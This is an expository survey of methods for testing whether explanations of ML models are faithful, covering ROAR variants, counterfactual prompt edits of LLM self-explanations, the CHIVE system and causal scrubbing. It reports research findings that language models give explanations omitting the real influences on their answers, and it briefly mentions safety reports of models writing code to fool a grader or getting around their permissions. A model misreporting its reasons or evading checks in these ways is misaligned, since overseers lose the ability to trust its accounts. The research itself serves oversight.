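| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 63.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 53.4 |

Hooker and colleagues set the companion test aside because its scores were close together. But the two columns also rank the methods differently. Integrated gradients do worse than random in one column and better than random in the other, and VarGrad is the best method in one and the worst in the other. If both columns measured how well a method finds the pixels the model relies on, their rankings should roughly match.

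### The retrained model is a different model

The main objection to ROAR is that the model in step 3 is not the model being explained. Its accuracy measures how much information about the label remains in the altered data, in a form that this kind of network can learn, rather than what the original model used.

Hooker and colleagues accept that the models differ but argue that the result is still informative. If accuracy drops, they consider it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original model. If accuracy does not drop, they suggest that either the pixels were useless to the model or the same information is available elsewhere in the input. Pixels could be useless because the model cannot represent how they relate to the label, for example if the model is linear and the relation is not.

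An example with two duplicated features shows how much the second reading leaves undetermined. Suppose the label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has features $x_1$ and $x_2$ that both equal the label, plus some features of pure noise. The original model outputs $x_1$ and ignores everything else, so a faithful explanation names $x_1$.

If we set $x_1$ to 0 and run the original model, it always outputs 0 and its accuracy falls to chance. If we retrain the model without $x_1$, it learns to output $x_2$ and is always right. ROAR therefore shows no drop in accuracy for the correct explanation, which names $x_1$. It also shows no drop for an explanation that names $x_2$, which the original model ignored, or for one that names noise.

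Hooker and colleagues address this by continuing to raise $k$. Accuracy collapses once both copies are removed, and the sudden drop reveals the redundancy. This would show that $x_1$ and $x_2$ together hold the information, but still not which of them the original model used. Photographs appear to contain a lot of this duplication, since a newly trained ResNet-50 does well with a random tenth of the pixels.

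The same gap exists in the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR. The least-squares weight on feature $i$ is proportional to

$$a_i - d_i\,\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2 + 0.01}$$

For the 12 features that don't depend on the label, $a_i = 0$, but the weight is generally not zero. These features contain the shared noise $\eta$, and the model uses them to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. Blanking them without retraining disrupts this subtraction, so accuracy falls. A retrained model can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another, so it loses little accuracy without the other 12. ROAR correctly shows that removing those 12 features loses little information about the label. But the original model did use them, and the test without retraining detected this.

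### Recursive ROAR for text

Text has the same redundancy. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model can infer the reviewer's opinion from "great" or from "liked". If a faithful attribution method selects only "great", ordinary ROAR masks that word, and the retrained model performs just as well using "liked".

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by recomputing the scores after every round. They mask the top 10% of tokens, retrain the model, apply the attribution method to the retrained model, and mask the next 10%, repeating these steps while leaving earlier masks in place. Once "great" is masked, the new model relies on "liked", so a faithful method now gives "liked" a high score and the next round removes it. In the example with duplicated features, the first round removes $x_1$ and the second removes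 $x_2$, after which the model performs at chance. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, this procedure, called Recursive ROAR, exactly matched the result of removing the informative features first when a linear model's weights served as the explanation, while ordinary ROAR fell short.

To summarise a whole curve, Madsen and colleagues divide the area between the random curve and the method's curve by the area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked:

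$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int (b(r) - p(r))\,dr}{\int (b(r) - b(1))\,dr}$$

where $r$ is the fraction of tokens masked, $p$ is performance under the method's ranking and $b$ is performance under random masking. A score of 0 means no better than random, and 100% means that performance would reach the floor at once.

They tested four attribution methods on eight datasets with an older recurrent network and the transformer RoBERTa, and no method was reliably best. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored $-13.9\%$ for the recurrent network and 56.7% for RoBERTa. On a set of long medical records, the gradient method beat random masking only in the recursive version, which suggests that redundancy had made the method look worse than it was.

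Recursion improves the test of the method but makes it less informative about any particular explanation, because from the second round on the method is explaining a new model. Madsen and colleagues state that their test therefore evaluates faithfulness for an architecture, not for a specific trained model. A good score is a reason to expect the method to work on models of that kind, which is weaker than evidence that "great" produced this model's prediction for this review.

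### Information that leaks through the mask

Masking can also add information. Suppose an attribution method correctly finds that "bad" is strong evidence for a negative review. Step 2 then masks "bad" in negative reviews but often leaves it in positive ones, such as "not bad at all". In the altered data, "bad" signals a positive review, and the retrained model can learn this. Madsen and colleagues found cases where performance rose as they masked more text, which should not happen if masking only removes information. They argue that this added information can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

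In images, the shape of the mask can reveal the class. If a method always greys out the bird, the grey patch has the outline of a bird, and a retrained model may recognise the species from that outline. In 2022, Rong and colleagues proposed a variant, Remove-and-Debias (ROAD), that fills each missing pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours so that the network cannot easily see where the mask was (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024, *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*). This works only for images because it relies on neighbouring pixels being similar. Another variant, Eval-X, measures the drop with a separate classifier trained on randomly masked images. Hase and colleagues object that such a classifier may not reflect what the original model relies on, the same objection raised earlier against ROAR.

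Even when the mask is hidden, its shape affects what is left of the picture. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two random masks, neither of which depends on any model, on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. One mask removed scattered pixels and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total area. With half of each image removed, the retrained model was right 71.0% of the time after scattered removal and 28.2% after the rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. Scattered removal leaves enough pixels to guess the missing ones, while a rectangle can remove the whole bird.

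This makes random pixels too easy a baseline for methods that select compact regions. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread across the image. Mask shape may therefore account for much of the lead that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared had. It would also explain the reversal in the companion test, since one compact patch conveys less about a scene than the same number of pixels spread over it. A fairer comparison would use random masks as compact as those of the method being tested.

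Song, Cha and Seo make the point more general with the data processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let $A$ be the attribution map for input $X$, and let $Z$ stand for the model and attribution method that produced it. If $\tilde{A}$ is a version of $A$ altered without looking at the model or the data, then

$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

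where $I(Z; A \mid X)$ is the information that the map carries about $Z$ once we know the input. If ROAR scores tracked this information, such processing should never improve them.

They then construct a case where it does. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair coins, each 0 or 1, and let the label be $X_1$. The map ranks $X_1$ first half the time and $X_2$ first the other half, depending on $Z$. ROAR sets the top-ranked coin to 0. When that coin is $X_2$, the label stays in the input, and a retrained model can reach at most 75% accuracy overall. A map that always ranks $X_1$ first contains no information about $Z$, but it makes ROAR remove the label every time. Accuracy then falls to 50%, so this map gets the better score.

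The replacement map in this example happens to favour the right coin, so the example shows only that such an improvement is possible. Song and colleagues tested whether it happens in practice by blurring real attribution maps on three image datasets. A Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78. Many of the differences were small, and the comparisons are not independent because they share datasets and methods. But the direction was consistent, and the smoothness of a method's masks closely predicted its ROAR accuracy, with $R^2$ between 0.82 and 0.95.

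A defender of ROAR could reply that an explanation with less information is not always worse. A scrambled map contains all the information in the original but is useless. Blurring a noisy map loses information but may bring its top-ranked pixels closer to those the model relies on, and the inequality cannot rule this out. The comparison between scattered pixels and rectangles is stronger evidence because neither mask contains an explanation that could be improved.

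Park and colleagues object instead that removing whole pixels is too crude. Suppose two images of different classes differ by 1 in one pixel and by 2 in another, and either difference is enough to tell them apart. One attribution method correctly scores the pixels 1 and 2, and another scores them 2 and 1. Accuracy drops only when both pixels are removed, so both methods get the same result. Their alternative, GOAR, gradually shifts each image in the direction opposite to its attribution map, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to turn the result back into a plausible picture before retraining. This gives less control over what is removed, since the generator may change other parts of the image.

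### Features with negative scores

Many attribution methods give negative scores to features that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so strongly negative features remain. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue that respected methods did worse than random because these features remained.

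Suppose that 30% of the images containing some visual feature show class A and 70% show class B. The feature is evidence for B, so a correct method gives it a negative score in images of A and a high positive score in images of B. ROAR then removes it from the B images and leaves it in the A images. Every image that still contains the feature now shows A, so the retrained model can use the feature to identify A with certainty, as with "bad" in film reviews.

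A feature can get a negative score even if it supports the predicted class. If two classes each have a logit of 0, each has a probability of 50%. A feature that adds 1 to the logit of class A and 3 to that of class B lowers the probability of A to $1/(1 + e^2)$, or about 12%, so its score for A is negative even though it raised A's logit. For the same reason, even parts of the object in a picture can get negative scores.

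Cai and colleagues propose several replacements for ROAR:

| Variant | What it removes | How it adapts the model |
|---|---|---|
| \|ROAR\| | Largest scores, ignoring sign | Retrains from scratch |
| KEAR | Lowest scores, keeping the top ones | Retrains from scratch |
| KAFT | Lowest scores | Briefly trains the original model further |
| KAFT-C | Lowest scores | Trains only the original model's final layer |
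| \|RAFT-C\| | Largest scores, ignoring sign | Trains only the original model's final layer |

KAFT-C uses a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the training rounds, which makes it about 100 times faster than KEAR. It also partly answers the objection about different models, because it leaves every layer except the last unchanged.

How well integrated gradients appeared to work depended on whether the test removed its top-ranked pixels (ROAR) or kept only those pixels (KEAR). On STL10, a set of small photographs, removing the top 90% of pixels under ROAR left an accuracy of 60.7%, against 60.2% for random pixels, so the method looked no better than random selection. Keeping the top 10% under KEAR gave 72.0%, well above the same random baseline. On handwritten digits, ROAR left 97.0%, against 78.6% for random pixels, which made integrated gradients look much worse than random selection,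 while KEAR gave 99.0%.

Part of this explanation fits the older ImageNet results. Hooker and colleagues had tried squaring the scores before ranking them, which is equivalent to ignoring their signs. This moved the basic methods from below the random baseline to slightly above it. Negative scores can therefore account for the worse-than-random results, but even with signs ignored, the basic methods are barely better than random at removing what the network needs.

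The case for the keep-first variants is weaker than it appears from the figures. Cai and colleagues count it in the variants' favour that they rank integrated gradients highest, as theory predicts, but the test is meant to check whether the theory holds for real models. The variants also do not always confirm the theory. On SwinT, an image transformer, integrated gradients did no better than random in either direction, which Cai and colleagues treat as a real failure of the method. Keeping pixels creates a class-dependent mask, just as removing them does, so a high score may still partly reflect information in the mask.

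### Fluent replacements without retraining

Retraining takes a lot of computation. To evaluate 18 attribution methods, Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider retraining tests among the more defensible because they control for unfamiliar inputs, but note that the computation required has kept them to small scales. They also recommend reporting several measures, since a method that ranks highest on one often ranks lowest on another.

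The alternative is to keep the original model and make the altered inputs look normal. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did this for text in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*. They trained a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. To test an attribution method, they masked the 10% of tokens it scored highest and had the editor fill the gaps to fit the opposite label. If the tested model's prediction did not flip, they masked another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. They counted a method as more faithful if it needed fewer changes to flip the prediction.

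They checked whether the edited texts were normal by measuring how improbable they were under the tested model. A text counted as off-distribution if it was more improbable than 99% of the original sentences. For a general-purpose version of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google, placeholder tokens made 93% to 100% of film-review sentences off-distribution, and plain deletion made 20% to 81% off-distribution, depending on the attribution method. With the editors, 1% to 11% were off-distribution.

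For a version of Gemma trained specifically to classify reviews, nearly every kind of replacement looked normal, including placeholders. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute this to training that makes a model less sensitive to odd text. The oddness of a replacement may therefore still affect the model's answers even when the replacement looks normal.

On the specialised model, one editor had to change an average of 33.5% of tokens when guided by gradient size and 44.6% when guided by random choice. With integrated gradients it had to change 45.7%, no better than random, though the experimenters averaged only five gradients per text, whereas Hooker and colleagues had used 25 per image. On the general-purpose model, the advantages over random choice shrank, and for news articles no method consistently beat it. The attribution methods ranked similarly across three editors, but on the general-purpose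 model the rankings from deleting tokens and from replacing them with placeholders agreed poorly with one another.

Fluent replacement avoids retraining, so the result applies to the model being explained. But a replacement can spoof the model, as resampling can inside a network. In "The film is good", an editor asked for a negative review can replace "is" with "isn't", which flips the prediction even though "is" contributed almost nothing to the original one. Comparison with randomly chosen positions helps, since the editor can use the same trick there, but not if one attribution method happens to favour positions where a small word can reverse the meaning.

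Hase and colleagues' comparison of replacement methods suggests the same problem. They removed random words from texts and measured how far accuracy fell. Accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower when they averaged the model's predictions over plausible replacement words than when they used a placeholder or made the model ignore the missing positions. They took the larger drop as a sign that the inputs were less familiar to the model. But a fluent replacement can also change the text's meaning, so that a correct prediction for the new text no longer matches the old label. A test of whether "good" produced the verdict therefore needs fluent replacements that don't suggest the opposite label, such as "The film is long".

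## Testing a model's stated reasons by editing its prompt

A language model might recommend a job applicant and cite her experience as the reason. If this explanation is faithful, deleting her experience from the prompt should change the answer, and deleting details the explanation doesn't mention should leave it the same. An experimenter can check both predictions by editing the prompt and asking again, without access to the model's weights. The edited prompt is usually still ordinary prose, like the fluent replacements used to test attribution methods.

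### Omitted and falsely cited influences

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, traits and age but never gender, so they omitted a factor that influenced its choice.

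The opposite error is citing an influence that had no effect. In another question, a Black man was fidgeting with his pockets and a White woman was asking about prices, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to say who was trying to buy drugs. It usually replied that it couldn't tell, and about half of its explanations gave the people's social identities as a reason. It gave that answer just as often when the prompt no longer mentioned race or gender.

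Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call an explanation complete if it cites everything that affects the answer, and sound if everything it cites affects the answer. An explanation can have either property without the other.

Deleting a detail from a prompt and swapping it can reveal different influences that a model's explanation omits. Matton and colleagues described a rich man checking an oven's temperature and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked who was "generally incompetent". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined", and their explanations cited the ambiguity of the question. Without the incomes, the question was just as ambiguous, but both models often chose the man asking for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models decline to choose when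 a prompt mentions social identity. Swapping the incomes revealed a separate bias: GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help when he was rich.

### Scoring explanations with a correlation

In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues proposed a test that compares a model's predictions with and without a word inserted into the prompt. If the prediction changes, the test checks whether the new explanation mentions the word. Siegel and colleagues objected that the test records whether the prediction changes but not how much the probabilities shift. A word that moves a label's probability from 49% to 51% can count as influential, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% may not. The test also can't penalise an explanation for mentioning irrelevant words.

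Their correlational counterfactual test measures the effect of an insertion by the total variation distance between the model's predictions before and after it:

$$\text{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

where $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are the probabilities of label $y$ before and after. The score is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the word:

$$\text{CCT} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_M[\text{TVD}] - \mathbb{E}_{\neg M}[\text{TVD}]}{\text{STD}(\text{TVD})}\sqrt{\frac{|M|\,|\neg M|}{|M \cup \neg M|^2}}$$

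Here $M$ is the set of examples whose explanations mention the inserted word, $\neg M$ is the rest, and STD is the standard deviation of the distances across all examples. Suppose four insertions produce distances of 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. If the explanations mention only the two words with distance 0.7, the score is $(0.6/0.3) \times 0.5 = 1$. If they mention only one of those words and one of the words with distance 0.1, the score is 0.

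In one case, the model had to judge whether "The horses are scrawny" follows from a description of a carriage ride. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the description gave a distance of 0.7, and the new explanation was that joyous horses are not scrawny.

The two tests can rank explanations in opposite orders. When Llama 2 70B answered before explaining, the older test found fewer omissions on a set of common-sense questions (24.1%) than on a set of sentence pairs (29.3%). But the newer test's correlation was also lower on the common-sense questions (0.083) than on the sentence pairs (0.411), which indicates less faithful explanations. The common-sense explanations repeated much of the question, so they mentioned inserted words whether or not the words mattered.

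Matton and colleagues used a similar correlation. For each concept in a question, such as the candidates' ages, they compared how far editing it shifted the model's answers with how often the explanations cited it. Because the correlation depends on relative differences between concepts, it can be high even when explanations cite concepts that had little effect. In a question about which of two office workers was productive, GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the workers were doing. Editing that detail had an effect of 0.03, about the same as editing the details the explanations never mentioned (0.02 and 0.03), yet the explanations scored 0.80. Researchers therefore need to report the absolute effects alongside the correlation.

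### Removing what the explanation leaves out

Luo and colleagues used removal to make the answer fit the explanation. Their method first asks the model for an answer and an explanation. A second language model lists the concepts in the prompt, marks those that the explanation credits, and deletes the others. The original model then answers the shortened prompt in a fresh conversation, and the method returns this new answer and its explanation. If $C(x)$ is the set of concepts in prompt $x$ and $\text{cr}(E)$ is the set that explanation $E$ credits, the new prompt is

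$$x' = x \ominus \big(C(x) \setminus \text{cr}(E)\big)$$

where $\ominus$ means deletion from the text. A deleted concept can't influence the new answer. The new explanation is complete if the second model made no mistakes and the new explanation credits the same concepts as the old one.

The first test of the method used multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options". Explanations were scored from 0 to 1 on how often they cited a hint that changed the answer. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.23 and Gemma-4-12B scored 0.12, and telling the models to ignore the user's opinion lowered both scores almost to 0. The method scores 1 by construction, since it deletes every hint that the explanation doesn't cite. It also raised the correlation between hints' effects and their citations from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. Much of this gain is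 also built in, because a deleted hint has no effect and isn't cited.

A harder test used a sample of 100 questions about social bias, each with several concepts. The number of influential but unmentioned concepts fell from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 19 to 10 for Gemma, but rose from 15 to 16 for Qwen3.5-9B. The smallest Qwen model was the least consistent in which concepts it cited, so the method deleted different concepts on different runs and introduced new hidden influences. The method also doesn't address false citations, and deleting one concept can change the meaning of the remaining text.

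Luo and colleagues designed the method as a repair, but comparing the two answers would also test the original explanation. If that explanation was complete, deleting everything it left out should not have changed the answer.

### Counterfactual simulatability

An explanation can also be judged by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. This property is called counterfactual simulatability. Luo and colleagues measured it as

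$$\frac{\text{acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

where the two accuracies are those of a predictor that sees the explanation and of one that sees only the answer. On the questions with hints, the models' ordinary explanations scored below zero, so they made the predictor worse.

Results vary with the task and the edits. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped people predict news summaries but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations helped both human and AI judges, but how much they helped depended on how the experimenters built the edited questions.

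A model can also propose the edit itself. According to *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models are better at finding edits that change their own decisions. Prompting them with a rationale made the edits smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less likely to change the decision.

### CHIVE: experiments on behaviour found in real conversations

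Most of these tests use planted hints or questions written to provoke bias. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find unexpected behaviour in ordinary use. They worked at Anthropic and its fellows programme, and took most of their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. CHIVE has four steps:

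1. Sample 30 responses to each prompt from the model under study.
2. Have another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses, flag an unexpected behaviour and write a yes-or-no question that identifies it.
3. Have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments on the behaviour. In each one it edits the prompt and samples 30 new responses, and a separate model applies the same yes-or-no question to every response.
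4. Have an independent judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and keep investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

The repeated sampling meets an objection in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which criticises faithfulness tests that treat a single run as definitive.

In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B explained a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With inputs 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Renaming only "max" reduced the error rate to about 17%, and renaming only "min" to about 7%, so the error depended mostly on the two names appearing together. Adding a comment that explained what each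 input did lowered the rate only to 73%.

Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the agent's written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they use the measured outcomes as ground truth. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard cases in between. With 30 responses to each version of the prompt and a frequency near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points. A change of 50 points is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but a "false" label means only that the experiment found little effect.

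### Why reading activations did not help

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test whether tools for reading a model's activations help explain its behaviour. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that a claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools: an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of an activation; or a sparse autoencoder with a written label for each feature. The predictor could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment.

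Each score in the table is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim about Gemma-3-27B as more likely than a random false one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Evidence available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
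| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools worked better than reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, and more tool calls didn't help.

The tools usually described the edited feature and the behaviour, both of which the predictor could already see in the conversation, but almost never described the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly included the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. That output also made Opus more likely to predict no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

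In one case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which led to the wrong prediction that changing the setting would have no effect.

Karvonen and colleagues have reservations about how far this result extends. Anyone who can sample from the model can run the edit instead of predicting its outcome, but Anthropic's safety reports use these tools mainly where no such check exists. The behaviours in those reports are also more sophisticated, such as writing code to fool a grader, and may be easier to read from activations. The reports often describe what a model knew or believed, not what would have changed its behaviour, but such descriptions often imply a counterfactual. For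 example, it is reassuring that a model "viewed" a way around its permissions as legitimate only if the model would not have taken it otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive for now. This seems right, since the tools failed even on simple behaviours whose causes an experimenter could check.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

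Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to answer yes or no to claims about their own responses. On new investigations, both became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. The training also carried over to planted hints, which it had not included. In one test, the models had to say whether their verdict on a moral dilemma would change if the user's stated opinion were removed. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of cases where the verdict would change and 9% of cases where it wouldn't. The larger model never answered yes before training, and afterwards did so in only 11% of the cases where the verdict would change.

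This improvement is not evidence of introspection. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about one of the two models, both predicted that model's behaviour equally well. Training models to write full explanations worked less well, because the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific errors that were stated confidently. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since reused CHIVE to produce training data about Qwen3.6-27B, with 10 responses per prompt instead of 30.

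### What a changed answer leaves open

An edit may change more than the experimenter intended. Matton and colleagues used a model to rewrite prompts, and in the question about buying drugs it changed the people's genders when it was supposed to change only their races. They relabelled the concept "social identities", but the experiment could not isolate the effect of race. CHIVE uses a model to discard edits that change several things, which removes about a tenth of the claims.

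Even a clean edit shows only that the edited text affected the answer, not how. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the share of answers giving that option by 64 to 68 percentage points compared with the same questions without the sentence. The comparison was necessary because the models chose those options about 22% of the time anyway. When asked afterwards to explain their answers, three of the four models tested cited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. The expert's opinion may have had no effect on how the explanation was generated, or it may have influenced the explanation without being mentioned. Prompt edits can't distinguish these possibilities.

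Finding that an explanation omitted one influence also doesn't show that the influence it cited had no effect. In another CHIVE investigation, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the show was moved from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, so the reasoning had left out the effect of position. Popularity may have mattered too. Testing that would require putting an obscure show at the top.

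### Two cues that point to the same answer

Suppose a question's correct answer is C, but the prompt contains two cues in favour of B: a professor's opinion and a tick beside option B. The model answers B and explains that it trusted the professor. An experimenter samples many answers to four versions of the prompt:

| Cues in the prompt | Answers of B |
|---|---|
| Professor and tick | 90% |
| Tick only | 90% |
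| Professor only | 90% |
| Neither | 20% |

Deleting both the professor's opinion and the tick lowers the share of B answers by 70 points, but deleting either one alone has no effect, because the remaining cue is enough to produce the same answers. Testing each cue separately therefore makes the explanation appear wrong to cite the professor's opinion and right to leave out the tick.

The table still doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful. One model might check for a tick only if it finds no expert opinion. Another might always combine the two cues, with either one enough to determine the answer. Both would produce the same four percentages, but the explanation would be complete only for the first model. The experimenter could make the cues conflict by having the professor choose D. An answer of D would show that the professor's opinion outweighs the tick when they disagree, but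 the model may handle agreeing cues differently.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured both necessity and sufficiency for eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The models matched fictional clients with financial advisers and named the three client details, out of 18, that had influenced them most. To measure necessity, Pawar and colleagues changed one detail and counted how often the recommendation changed. To measure sufficiency, they kept one detail, replaced the other 17 with "unknown" and counted how often the recommendation stayed the same. The two measures ranked the cited details quite differently, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.35 across models.

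On either measure, at least one unmentioned detail scored higher than the weakest cited one in 58% of responses. This probably overstates how badly the models chose, because it compares the best of 15 unmentioned details with the worst of three cited ones, and each score came from only three trials. In a second task, the models rated how risky a prompt was. Replacing a risky passage with another of the same kind changed the rating about 31% of the time, so some of the apparent effect of removing a passage may come from rewording alone.

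Luo and colleagues delete everything that an explanation leaves out, which avoids part of the problem with redundant cues. If the model in the example had claimed to choose B on the merits, their method would delete both cues together and expose their influence. CHIVE's filter for single changes, by contrast, discards edits that remove two cues together but keeps edits that remove one, so a real but redundant influence can enter the test set labeled "false".

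## Causal scrubbing

The tests described so far mostly remove what an explanation names and count a change in behaviour in its favour. In causal scrubbing, the experimenter swaps all the activations that should be replaceable without changing the model's behaviour if the explanation is right. The swaps are made at once, and unchanged behaviour counts in the explanation's favour. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, introduced the method in 2022. The new activations come from other inputs, as in resampling ablation, so each component still produces values it really takes.

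Ablating everything outside a circuit to test whether the circuit is sufficient already uses part of this idea. But Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues pointed out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work, that ablation suits claims about which components matter, not claims about what information each one processes. Causal scrubbing tests both kinds of claim because it also swaps activations inside the circuit. If a component represents only whether a number is above 3, its activation for 5 should work as well as its activation for 8.

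### What a hypothesis consists of

A hypothesis has three parts:

- a graph $G$ of the model's computation, in which each node is an activation and each edge shows that one activation feeds into another
- an interpretation graph $I$, whose nodes compute things a person can understand, such as whether the first number is above 3
- a mapping $c$ from each node of $I$ to the node of $G$ that is supposed to represent it

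The graph $G$ has to give the same output as the model on every input in the dataset, but researchers can draw it in any form that does so. They can group many attention heads into one node, or split an activation $a$ into an estimate and an error:

$$a(x) = \phi(x) + (a(x) - \phi(x))$$

Researchers can then test the claim that only the estimate $\phi(x)$ matters. The mapping must preserve connections, so if one node feeds another in $I$, the corresponding nodes in $G$ must be connected. Under the hypothesis, any node of $G$ without a counterpart in $I$ is unimportant.

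The mapping does not specify which activation stands for which meaning, so the test checks only whether inputs that give the same value at a node of $I$ are interchangeable at the corresponding node of $G$. Redwood Research considers this enough for the hypotheses researchers usually propose, but not enough to catch every wrong one.

### The algorithm on a small example

In Redwood's example, each input contains three numbers and a label, $(z_1, z_2, z_3, y)$. Activations A, B and C are each computed from the numbers, and D combines them into a prediction of the label. Under the hypothesis, A represents whether $z_1 > 3$, B represents whether $z_2 > 3$, and D represents whether at least one of these is true, while C and $z_3$ don't matter.

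Consider the inputs (5, 6, 7, True) and (8, 0, 4, True). The first number is above 3 in both, so replacing A's activation on one input with its activation on the other should do no harm. The algorithm makes as many such replacements as the hypothesis allows, working backwards from the output. One run might go as follows, with numbers from 0 to 9:

1. Draw a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7, True). Its label is the one the run will use for scoring.
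2. The prediction comes from D, and the OR is true for the reference input. Draw another input for which it is true, say one with the numbers (1, 9, 2).
3. D depends on A and B. In (1, 9, 2), the first number is not above 3 but the second is. For A, draw an input whose first number is also not above 3, say (2, 7, 0). For B, draw one whose second number is above 3, say (0, 4, 8). For C, draw any input, say (6, 1, 5).
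4. Only the first number should matter to A, so keep the 2 and take the other numbers from a random input, say (9, 3, 1). A now runs on (2, 3, 1). In the same way, B keeps the 4, takes the rest from (7, 2, 6), and runs on (7, 4, 6).
5. Compute D from these activations of A, B and C, and compare its prediction with the label True.

If the hypothesis is right, A represents "no", B represents "yes", and D predicts the label as it would have on the reference input. The model received pieces of five other inputs and none of the reference input's own numbers. The experimenter repeats this many times and averages the loss, a measure of how bad the predictions are.

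In general, suppose the algorithm needs an activation for node $n$ of the interpretation and the current input is $x$. For each node $p$ that feeds into $n$, it draws a new input

$$x' \sim \text{Uniform}\{x' \in D : p(x') = p(x)\}$$

where $D$ is now the dataset, and repeats the procedure for $p$ with $x'$ as the current input. Activations that feed into the corresponding node of $G$ but have no counterpart in the interpretation all come from one random input. The experimenter could instead draw a separate input for each of them, but the result would then depend on how finely the graph divides the model. As the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proves, the procedure makes the mixture of inputs as random as possible while each node of the interpretation still receives its usual combinations of values.

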